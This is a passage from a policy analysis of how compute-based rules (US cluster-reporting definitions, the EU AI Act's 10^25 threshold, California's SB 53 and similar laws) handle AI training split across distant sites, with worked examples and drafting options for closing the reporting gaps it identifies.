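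Epoch AI reads one study of DiLoCo as showing that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. At that rate, three sites would need about 1.24 times as many operations for equal quality. Those extra operations would lengthen the company's run across the three cities from 24 days to 30, still far less than the 72 days a single site would need.

None of the three cluster definitions treats these sites as one cluster. The 2023 order excludes them because they are in different cities, as it did the sites joined by fast fiber. Under the 2024 texts, the fast-fiber case was arguable, but sites joined by a 5 Gbit/s connection clearly don't qualify. The whole link is far below 100 Gbit/s, and a single channel or one server's share can only be slower.

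Douillard and colleagues call the network that carries the fragments in their system "the data-center network", although they also ran the system across four regions. A reviewer could cite that wording to support a broad reading of "data center networking", but the links would still fail the speed condition. The company must therefore judge its three sites separately.

### Is the gap too large to matter?

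A common reply is that low-communication training is less efficient than ordinary training, and that the models it has produced are too small to worry regulators. The AI news outlet Transformer expresses this view in the title of its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what it estimated for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

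The compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that both trends would continue and did not expect internet runs to catch up this decade.

Covenant-72B is consistent with this caution. Its training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within the range that Epoch AI gave, near the top. That is about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, whose developers published their report 15 months earlier. The increase amounts to roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

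The main obstacle for volunteer and other loosely organized networks is getting enough chips. Epoch AI looked at how much computing power such networks had assembled in the past. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days at that speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's threshold for models. Kryś and colleagues warn that even this comparison overstates the capacity of such networks, because training an AI model is very different from simulating proteins.

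The Bitcoin network suggests a higher limit. Epoch AI values its equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center that could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in a training run. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly for their computing, and nobody has shown that a shared AI model could attract money on that scale.

The reply is convincing for networks of volunteers and small companies, but much weaker for a company that already has tens of thousands of chips at each of a few sites, like the one in the example. Such a company doesn't have to find more chips, and it loses little efficiency because the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI extrapolates that, to match the quality a single cluster would reach, three sites would need 1.24 times as many operations and 10,000 participants would need six times as many.

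Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. That is probably right for their largest runs, at least while power and land are available. But Google's research shows another reason to use the same methods. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent hardware failures, eight decoupled groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for ordinary data parallelism, because a failure in one group did not stop the others.

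Google also tested adding spare chips in other places partway through a run. When four times as many chips were available for half of the work, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary data parallelism. A company might adopt the methods for either reason and then find it could also train over its existing connections.

No frontier developer appears to have announced a model trained this way over slow links, so for now a cluster test misses little because of them. The sub-threshold sites with fast links that Google probably used for Gemini 2.5 are a bigger gap. The slow-link gap is small because of the cost and supply of chips, not the link-speed condition, and those could change even if the rules stay the same.

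### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues argue that policy discussions often confuse distributed and decentralized training because both use the same methods. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across sites it owns or rents. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their machines and no central body controls the run. They consider decentralized training harder to govern. They expect distributed training mostly to help the leading companies get around limits on electrical power and keep their lead.

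Reporting rules depend on the same distinction. A government can ask a single company about all its sites, but in a fully decentralized run nobody holds all the machines or knows everyone who holds some of them. Kryś and colleagues add that there might be no one able to stop such a run if it turned out to be dangerous, and that more groups would be able to build capable models. They expect this to apply especially to post-training, the later stage that improves a finished model's skills, because it needs less communication.

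In both situations, a customer could split one run among several cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues think that this will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

As of 2025, no training project was fully decentralized, and Covenant-72B isn't either. Anyone could contribute updates, but a program called a validator scored them and chose which to include in each round. Covenant AI designed the model and the training recipe, so a government that wanted information would have known whom to ask.

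A cluster test still would not have found the run, even without the conditions on place and link speed. Twenty servers with eight B200s each total about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, 1/250 of the threshold in the order. Only a much lower limit, such as the 16 H100s in one proposal for an international agreement, would cover a single participant, whose eight B200s equal about 20 H100s.

Kryś and colleagues do not argue that governments should prevent decentralized training, which could let people contribute private data without handing it over and could weaken the hold of a few companies on AI. They expect the number and quality of chips to remain decisive, so export controls on chips would remain useful. They suggest that these controls could focus more on a chip's memory and on the links inside each server. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between sites, but each site still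 needs fast connections among its own chips to train its copy of the model.

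## Counting a model's training compute instead: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Thresholds on a model's training compute avoid the gaps in the cluster tests because they count operations wherever the machines are. The EU AI Act's threshold has applied since August 2025, and California, New York and South Korea have adopted their own. The weakness of these thresholds is that developers supply the total, and officials have little to check it against.

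### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model's "provider" is the person or organization that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also document their models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it.

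Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). This presumption applies regardless of where the chips are, how they connect or who owns them.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order, so a much smaller company can reach it. At 40 percent of peak performance, about 3,200 H100s perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. At $1.44 per chip-hour, that run costs about $10 million.

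The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers. The amendment did not change the compute threshold. The official copy of the Act as of July 27, 2026 labels amended passages, and there are no such labels in Article 51 or in Article 52, which sets the procedure.

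Whether the EU AI Act applies to a model depends on where the model is made available, not on where the chips are. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in France is a provider under the Act and has to appoint a representative in the EU. If the company never makes the model available in the EU, it generally falls outside the rules, however much compute it used. An American cluster test, by contrast, would have covered hardware regardless of where the finished model was sold.

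### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these terms. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

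The Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, because companies plan such runs and allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is over 10^25, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the provider has to monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed 10^25.

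A company with many chips can finish much of a training run in the two weeks allowed for notice. The example company's 120,000 H100s, at 40 percent of peak, perform 10^25 operations in about 2.4 days and 10^26 in about 24. If the company estimated its compute the day before starting a 10^26-operation run and used the full two weeks, the notice would reach the Commission on day 13, when the run was more than half finished. Officials could reply that the company must have known earlier, when it reserved the chips. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify in the last two weeks before training, which would settle when notice is due.

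The notice has to include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. The Commission does not ask for a list of sites. A provider that estimates from its hardware would probably mention how many chips it used, but it could give the same description whether the chips were in one building or spread across three cities.

A provider can argue in its notice that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, and the provider can support this with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26. It will not accept safety measures as a reason, because the risk still exists if the company has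 to keep controlling it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that fails to give a required notification risks both designation and a fine.

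Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to protect the model matters for split training because the example company would have a full copy of the model at each of its three sites, and a thief could take the parameters from any of them.

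### Which operations count

A total is only useful if everyone includes the same things. The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from pre-training to later fine-tuning. The guidelines also list what to include and what to leave out:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| all computation that directly changes the parameters | testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
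| generating training data that is not public, including data the provider then discards | generating data that anyone can access |
| training any existing models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or starts from | training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |
| | training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
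| | repeating calculations to save memory |

Counting the compute used to generate training data can raise a model's total substantially. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, while training on one takes roughly six. If a company has a trillion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens, it uses about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. All of that compute counts, even if the company keeps only a tenth of the text. The machines that generate the text may be far from those that train the new model, in which case a cluster test would not connect them.

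The Commission does not mention training over several sites or the distance between them. Its nearest rule says that a provider combining several models, for instance by averaging their parameters, must add up the compute that went into each. Low-communication training is similar, because the sites average copies that they have trained separately. A company therefore could not avoid the threshold by describing its run as three separate models of 4 × 10^24 operations that it later merged, because the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 and it would have to notify the Commission.

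The rules for parent models leave a gap. A developer can train a large model with 10^26 operations and then train a smaller one on its outputs with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability. The operations used to produce the outputs count toward the smaller model's total, but the parent's 10^26 training operations do not. The gap is small when one company owns both models and has already notified the Commission of the parent, and larger when someone else owns the parent.

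The Frontier Model Forum's principles also focus on the operations that go into the finished model, rather than all the compute a company uses on a project. This is a sensible way to compare models, though the Forum's member developers stand to benefit from it, because a narrower count leaves more models under any given threshold. A common method matters more than exactly which operations it counts. If one developer includes the compute used to generate data and another does not, two identical models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

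### Estimating from hardware or from the model

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute and describes two. The first is the same hardware formula that relates a cluster's capacity to training compute. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

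The second method counts the operations that the model's design requires, whatever the hardware, usually at six per parameter per training token. By that formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needed about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

Both methods avoid the problem that made the cluster tests hard to apply. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number of bits, and a training run involves the same number of multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A provider that uses the hardware method has to use the same peak throughout the calculation. If it measures its chips' use against their 8-bit peak and then multiplies by the 16-bit peak, it will report half the true total.

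The design-based formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction at a time. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the chips do not perform calculations with the rest. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

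An estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A report of 10^26 can mean anything from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. The margin matters mainly for models near the 10^25 threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 may be using 1.04 × 10^25, and the Commission does not explain how to treat such a case. The provider would be wise to notify anyway, since the duty extends to a total that it can reasonably foresee, and it can contest the label in the same notice.

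### The example company under the EU test

The company plans to train a dense model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations by the design-based formula. The hardware formula gives about 10^26 operations for the company's three sites over 24 days. The two results agree to within a few percent, and neither formula uses the distance between the cities.

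| Arrangement | Operations | Days of training | Cluster report under the 2023 order? | Notice under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s in one building | 10^26 | 24 | yes | yes |
| One 40,000-chip site | 10^26 | 72 | no | yes |
| Three sites, fast fiber | 10^26 | 24 | no | yes |
| Three sites, 5 Gbit/s internet links | 1.24 × 10^26 | 30 | no | yes |

The figures in the "cluster report" column assume 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The last row includes the 1.24-fold penalty that Epoch AI's estimate implies for three sites. Slow links keep the company out of scope under a cluster test, but they increase its total training compute under a model threshold.

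Split runs are somewhat harder to measure with the hardware method. Suppose one site has 40,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak, and another has 40,000 Blackwells, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, running at 30 percent. The Commission suggests averaging the peak speeds of different chips, weighted by the number of each. Multiplying that average by the 80,000 chips and the average rate of use, 35 percent, gives 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second. Calculating each site separately gives the correct figure of 4.6 × 10^19. The difference is well within 30 percent, but it grows if one site spends much of its time waiting for slow links. A company with several sites should calculate each one separately and add the results.

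### Who answers when many parties contribute machines

The Act's duties for a model fall on its provider, and the European Commission has explained who that is in a few shared arrangements. If one company has another build a model and then puts it on the market itself, the company that commissioned the model is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a website that hosts models, the provider is the developer, not the host. When a consortium has different people or organizations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and the Commission will judge each case individually.

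Suppose three companies each contribute one of the example sites to a joint model. Each site performs about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the coordinator has to notify the Commission of the total, 10^26. The design-based method suits shared projects because the coordinator can calculate this total from the number of parameters and tokens, without the other companies' machine logs. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that lending machines makes a company a provider, so the other two would probably have no obligations.

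Covenant-72B fits the coordinator rule fairly well, because Covenant AI designed the model and ran the project. Its training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is far below the threshold for systemic risk but above 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally considers a text-generating model to be general-purpose. If Covenant AI offers the model in the EU in the course of business, it has at least some of the basic duties.

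A project with no coordinator would be a harder case. A provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and someone could download the finished model and sell it in the EU without having done either. No such project existed as of 2025, so a drafter can reasonably treat this as a future problem.

The Commission has a separate rule for companies that further train someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it doesn't know that number and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

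This leaves a gap at the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company stopped below the threshold, and the second added less than a third of the original compute, too little to become a provider. If the second company had added 4 × 10^24, it would be the provider and would have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The gap is small because a single company that adds less than a third cannot bring a model from under the threshold to more than 1.33 × 10^25.

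### A figure that only the developer can work out

No EU rule requires cloud providers or chip owners to report large clusters, so officials have no list of hardware to compare with the training compute a developer reports.

Records of chip use would give an auditor only a rough estimate of training compute. The example company's run takes about 69 million H100-hours. Chips usually run at 20 to 60 percent of peak, so an auditor with complete bills for those hours could conclude only that the total was between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. The company could also claim that it used some of the hours for failed experiments, which do not count. The auditor could therefore catch a report that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that was wrong by half. The number of parameters and training tokens would give a tighter figure, but those also come from the developer.

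Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can at least demand such records. Christoph describes its powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The office can:

- require documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code;
- require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

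Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluating a finished model gives only indirect evidence of its compute, because two models with similar scores can have used very different amounts of training compute. Checking a compute total therefore depends on the power to demand information.

The AI Office has already used its power to request information. It sent the first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office may have asked about compute under one of those headings,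 but compute does not seem to have been a priority.

For now, the office relies first on technical dialogues with companies and keeps its formal powers as a fallback, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Christoph calls the unit that oversees models with systemic risk small, and cites a recommendation that the EU expand this supervision to at least 160 people by 2030.

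Self-reporting is probably not a serious weakness for the largest developers. A company that trains with 10^26 operations or more is at least ten times over the 10^25 threshold, its customers can see how capable its models are, and it has little to gain by denying that it crossed the threshold. A company near 10^25 is more tempted to underreport, because a favorable choice about what to count lets it avoid the heavier duties. Insiders are a better check on such companies than hardware records, because an engineer who worked on a run knows roughly how large it was. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel and a complaint tool.

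### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, and the same objection applies to any compute threshold. Regulators cannot tell from the number of operations what a model can do or who uses it. DeepSeek's V3 competed with the leading models of late 2024, although its training used a third of the operations set as the EU threshold. Better training methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given level of ability. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer over each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

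The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the best one available. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate without much difficulty. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend compute as a first filter for identifying, before testing is possible, which models deserve a closer look, but they do not think it should decide by itself what precautions a developer takes. The EU's version mostly follows this design, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Neither correction is automatic, and an official has to notice a model like V3 before designating it.

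The 10^25 figure is more open to challenge than the idea of a compute threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also support a revision. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

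Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which now use far more than 10^25 operations, so its definition supports raising the threshold. If the purpose is instead to catch models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as being able to help build a weapon, the threshold should fall, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less compute. The case for raising it is stronger under the Act as written. A threshold of 10^26 would still cover the example company, though only just.

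### SB 53 and the other thresholds at 10^26

California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute behind an earlier model if the developer builds on one. The law applies to a developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, even before it reaches the total.

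SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters. Under SB 53, cloud providers do not have to identify their customers, and nobody has to report a cluster. The only cluster in the law is CalCompute, a public cluster that a state consortium is to draw up plans for.

Developers also do not have to tell the state how much compute they used. Before releasing a new frontier model, they have to publish a report covering details such as its intended uses. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Attorney General can seek penalties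 of up to $1 million per violation. To show that a developer should have complied, the state would first have to establish, without a reported estimate, that the developer's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs at a cost above $5 million, which addressed the gap the EU leaves for parent models. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree under it sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

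| Law | Threshold | Further condition | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | the provider offers the model in the EU | a notice with the estimated compute, within two weeks |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | more than 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for the main duties | incident reports, within 72 hours |
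| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | advanced technology with serious and wide effects on people's safety or rights | results of the developer's risk management |

The example company's run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations is about ten times the EU threshold but only 2 percent over the other three. In California, the outcome could depend on whether the operations used to generate training data count. Legislators did not address this, and they set no margin of error. If the company trained over ordinary internet links, the extra operations would bring its total to about 1.26 × 10^26, and these questions would no longer affect the outcome.

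## Writing a cluster definition that covers split training

A reporting threshold for models covers split training, but officials have little to check a developer's reported figure against. A list of large hardware holdings would help, as long as the cluster definition includes companies that spread their chips over several sites. A drafter could start from the 2024 federal text, which sets minimums of 300 Gbit/s for links and 10^20 operations per second for capacity. The law firm Steptoe gives the exact wording in its summary, *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*.

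There are five main ways to rewrite that text. The table shows what officials would learn from each about the example company's 120,000 H100s in three cities and about two variations on the example. None of the five depends on the speed of the links between the cities.

| Trigger | One company owns all three sites | One company rents each site from a different provider | Three companies own one site each and train a model together |
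|---|---|---|---|
| One holder's total is above 10^20 | reportable | reportable, if renting counts as control | not reportable |
| Machines on one training run total more than 10^20 | reportable | reportable | reportable |
| One site is above 10^19 | three separate reports | three separate reports | three separate reports |
| Chip register and sellers' notices | the chips and their owner | the chips, but not the customer | the chips, but not the joint run |
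| Cloud provider's total for each customer | nothing | the customer, if officials combine the reports | nothing |

### Adding up everything one company controls

The simplest rewrite deletes the conditions on place and link speed and counts all of a company's chips together:

> Any person who controls AI chips with a total capacity above 10^20 operations per second shall report them, wherever the chips are.

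The example company's total is about 1.2 × 10^20 in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would have to report regardless of whether its sites were connected by private fiber or the ordinary internet. Under the 2024 text, a fast enough network could turn a cloud provider's sites across a continent into one "cluster". The wording here avoids that odd result because the provider would just list its sites.

The Future of Life Institute came close to this in 2024, when it asked Commerce to make US data centers and cloud providers report the types and numbers of their chips and their total computing power. The January 2025 export rule on AI chips also counted by company. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, a buyer using one of the rule's exceptions had to notify Commerce when it reached a yearly maximum. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but for reasons unrelated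 to counting by company.

Adding up chip speeds still requires a common unit, because the same chip has different speeds in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the product is the same. Export controls use the same measure, called total processing performance.

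On that scale, 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic equals 1.6 billion. Google's pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips exceeds 10^20 operations per second only in 4-bit arithmetic. It comes to about 480 million on the scale, so it would not be reportable.

More companies would have to report under a total than under the 2024 text, but probably not many more. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 40,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's design for 23 linked sites. A university or small firm is very unlikely to own that much hardware.

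A bigger drawback is that officials would learn little from some reports. A company with 120,000 chips spread across hundreds of small data centers, all answering customers' questions, would report the same total as the example company. Officials can tell the two apart only if the report breaks the total down by site. MIRI (2024) asked Commerce to collect each cluster's location and capacity, the types and numbers of its chips, and the specifications of the links between them. A drafter could also require the specifications of the links between sites. Companies would then report location and link speed, but neither would determine whether they had to report.

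The drafter also has to define "controls". The definition should include subsidiaries, including foreign ones, which the 2024 text did not clearly cover. If it also includes exclusive use for, say, 30 days or more, a customer that rents one site from each of three providers would have to count the three sites together. The providers may report the same chips as the customer, so officials would need to avoid counting them twice. Three companies that each own one site and train a model jointly would still have nothing to report, since none of them controls 10^20 operations per second.

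### Joining machines by the work they do

To cover joint projects, a drafter can define the cluster by the training run:

> Machines that one or more persons use, or plan to use within six months, to train the same model are one cluster.

Scher and colleagues include a similar condition in their treaty, which counts chips as one cluster if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Workloads include more than training. For example, a company that answers users' questions from 20 data centers behind one website may be performing one workload, so a rule about training should specify training workloads.

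This wording loses much of the early notice that a cluster test provides, because a company with idle chips and no settled plans has no joint training run to report.

The wording is also hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the treaty already prohibited joint use above its limits, but notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector at one site can see that the machines are training something, but cannot easily tell whether machines in another city are training the same model.

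Read literally, the wording also covers a one-day trial. At 40 percent of peak, the three sites perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in a day, about 4 percent of the 10^26 federal model threshold. A minimum number of operations for the run would exclude such trials.

The drafter also has to decide which machines are "training" the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate non-public training data counts toward a model's total training compute. If a US drafter copied that approach, a site that generates the data and a site that trains on it would form one cluster.

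The rule must also settle who files the report. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from a think tank that opposed the rule's compute thresholds, points out that open-source projects often have no clear owner and that many contributors work informally or across borders. The Center was discussing ownership of finished models, but the same difficulty arises with hardware, because a volunteer with one server cannot know how much hardware the whole project uses. A drafter can avoid this by requiring the coordinator to report, much as the EU guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider.

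The Future of Life Institute proposed a simpler way to learn about joint use, in which developers would report what hardware they used for any training the rule covers. Officials could compare those reports with the owners' lists, although they would often learn of the joint use only after the run had started.

A definition could cover any machines able to train one model together, whether or not anyone plans to use them that way. It would count almost any two data centers as one cluster, because low-communication methods work over links of a few gigabits per second. It would therefore cover roughly the same companies as a rule based on each owner's total computing capacity, but it would add a technical question that lawyers could dispute.

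### Lowering the capacity figure

A definition that counts several sites as one cluster can still miss split training if its capacity threshold is too high. Two of the example sites have a combined peak of only 8 × 10^19 operations per second, yet at 40 percent of that peak they could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days.

A drafter can derive a better figure from the model threshold and the longest training run the rule should cover. For 10^26 operations in four months, the figure is about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 24,000 H100s. The same capacity in Blackwells would cost about $390 million. The Future of Life Institute suggests a still lower figure, 10^19. Either figure would make each example site reportable on its own.

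The lowest proposal comes from Scher and colleagues. Their treaty would require monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", which they define as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" whose "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory" exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. That capacity is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, some 6,300 times below 10^20. Chips are a networked cluster if they

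- are "physically co-located",
- have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between separate servers, adding up all the connections, or
- work together over a network.

The treaty joins its conditions with "or", so each one widens the definition, whereas the American texts use "and", which makes each added condition narrow it. Three sites with 5 Gbit/s internet links are too far apart to meet the first condition and their links are too slow for the second, but they meet the third when they train together. Scher and colleagues also specify whether the speed threshold applies to one cable or all of them, which the American texts left open. They set it at 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident.

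The definition begins with "any set of AI chips" and doesn't require any link between them. Read literally, it covers 17 H100s with 17 owners in 17 countries, and the rest of the definition has no effect. Scher and colleagues cannot intend that, because another article lets smaller groups of chips stay unmonitored if nobody combines them into a covered cluster. A drafter who borrows the text should write "any set of AI chips under one person's control".

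The figure of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. At half of their 8-bit peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the treaty would require monitoring, and two years to perform 10^24, above which it would ban training. The same two-year calculation with a model threshold of 10^26 gives 1,600 H100s, so a drafter whose aim is reporting has no reason to copy the 16.

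MIRI's original text limited only computing capacity. In April 2026, MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modelled split training, found that a limit on compute alone leaves a gap, and proposed adding a limit on chip memory. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests that a memory limit might be sufficient. Each example site has about 3.2 million gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit would not change its status. This limit matters only in a rule meant to reach very small clusters.

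*The Closing Window* warns that lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues agree that it would be harder. They think officials could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

A 16-chip limit would affect universities first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, and Scher and colleagues put the cost at about $500,000 in 2025. According to the summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a room with roughly 50 to 160 gaming computers might also count, although few hobbyists own that many.

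Commerce's estimate for its 2024 rule implies at least 333 hours of work a year for each company. If 1,000 labs and small firms had to do the same, they would spend at least 333,000 hours, a year's work for about 160 people. Officials would also have to read the reports. Feldgoise and Dohmen similarly warned that a threshold set too low for models would flag more of them than anyone could review.

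One answer is to ask small owners for less. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version of their treaty, which would first cover sites of more than 100,000 chips and then lower the threshold to 10,000. A reporting rule could make such tiers permanent by requiring a full report from the largest owners and a one-page registration from other owners above 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s.

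A lower figure weakens the connection between owning chips and being able to build something dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation considers compute a poor measure of risk at any level. It wants reporting thresholds that depend on models' performance and change as capabilities do, and notes that the government's AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines based on evaluating capabilities. This is a good argument about which models deserve scrutiny, but it is weaker against hardware reports because officials want those before there is a model to test.

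*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a broader objection by Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that a government could regulate it in general only by taking complete control of the networked machines people use for everything else, which Mueller thinks is unrealistic. This is a serious objection to a 16-chip limit, but a much weaker one to a rule for companies with several hundred million dollars' worth of chips. Such companies already deal with regulators over power, land and taxes.

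Some bills in the current Congress define AI data centers by electrical power instead of computing capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* reports that their thresholds range from 20 to 100 megawatts, and suggests they vary because AI data centers are hard to distinguish from traditional ones. Each example site would draw more than 50 megawatts, so some of these thresholds would cover it and others might not. Officials can check power use with the electricity company, so it is a good way to test an owner's report. But a definition based on power would also cover many data centers with few AI chips.

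### Registering chips instead of clusters

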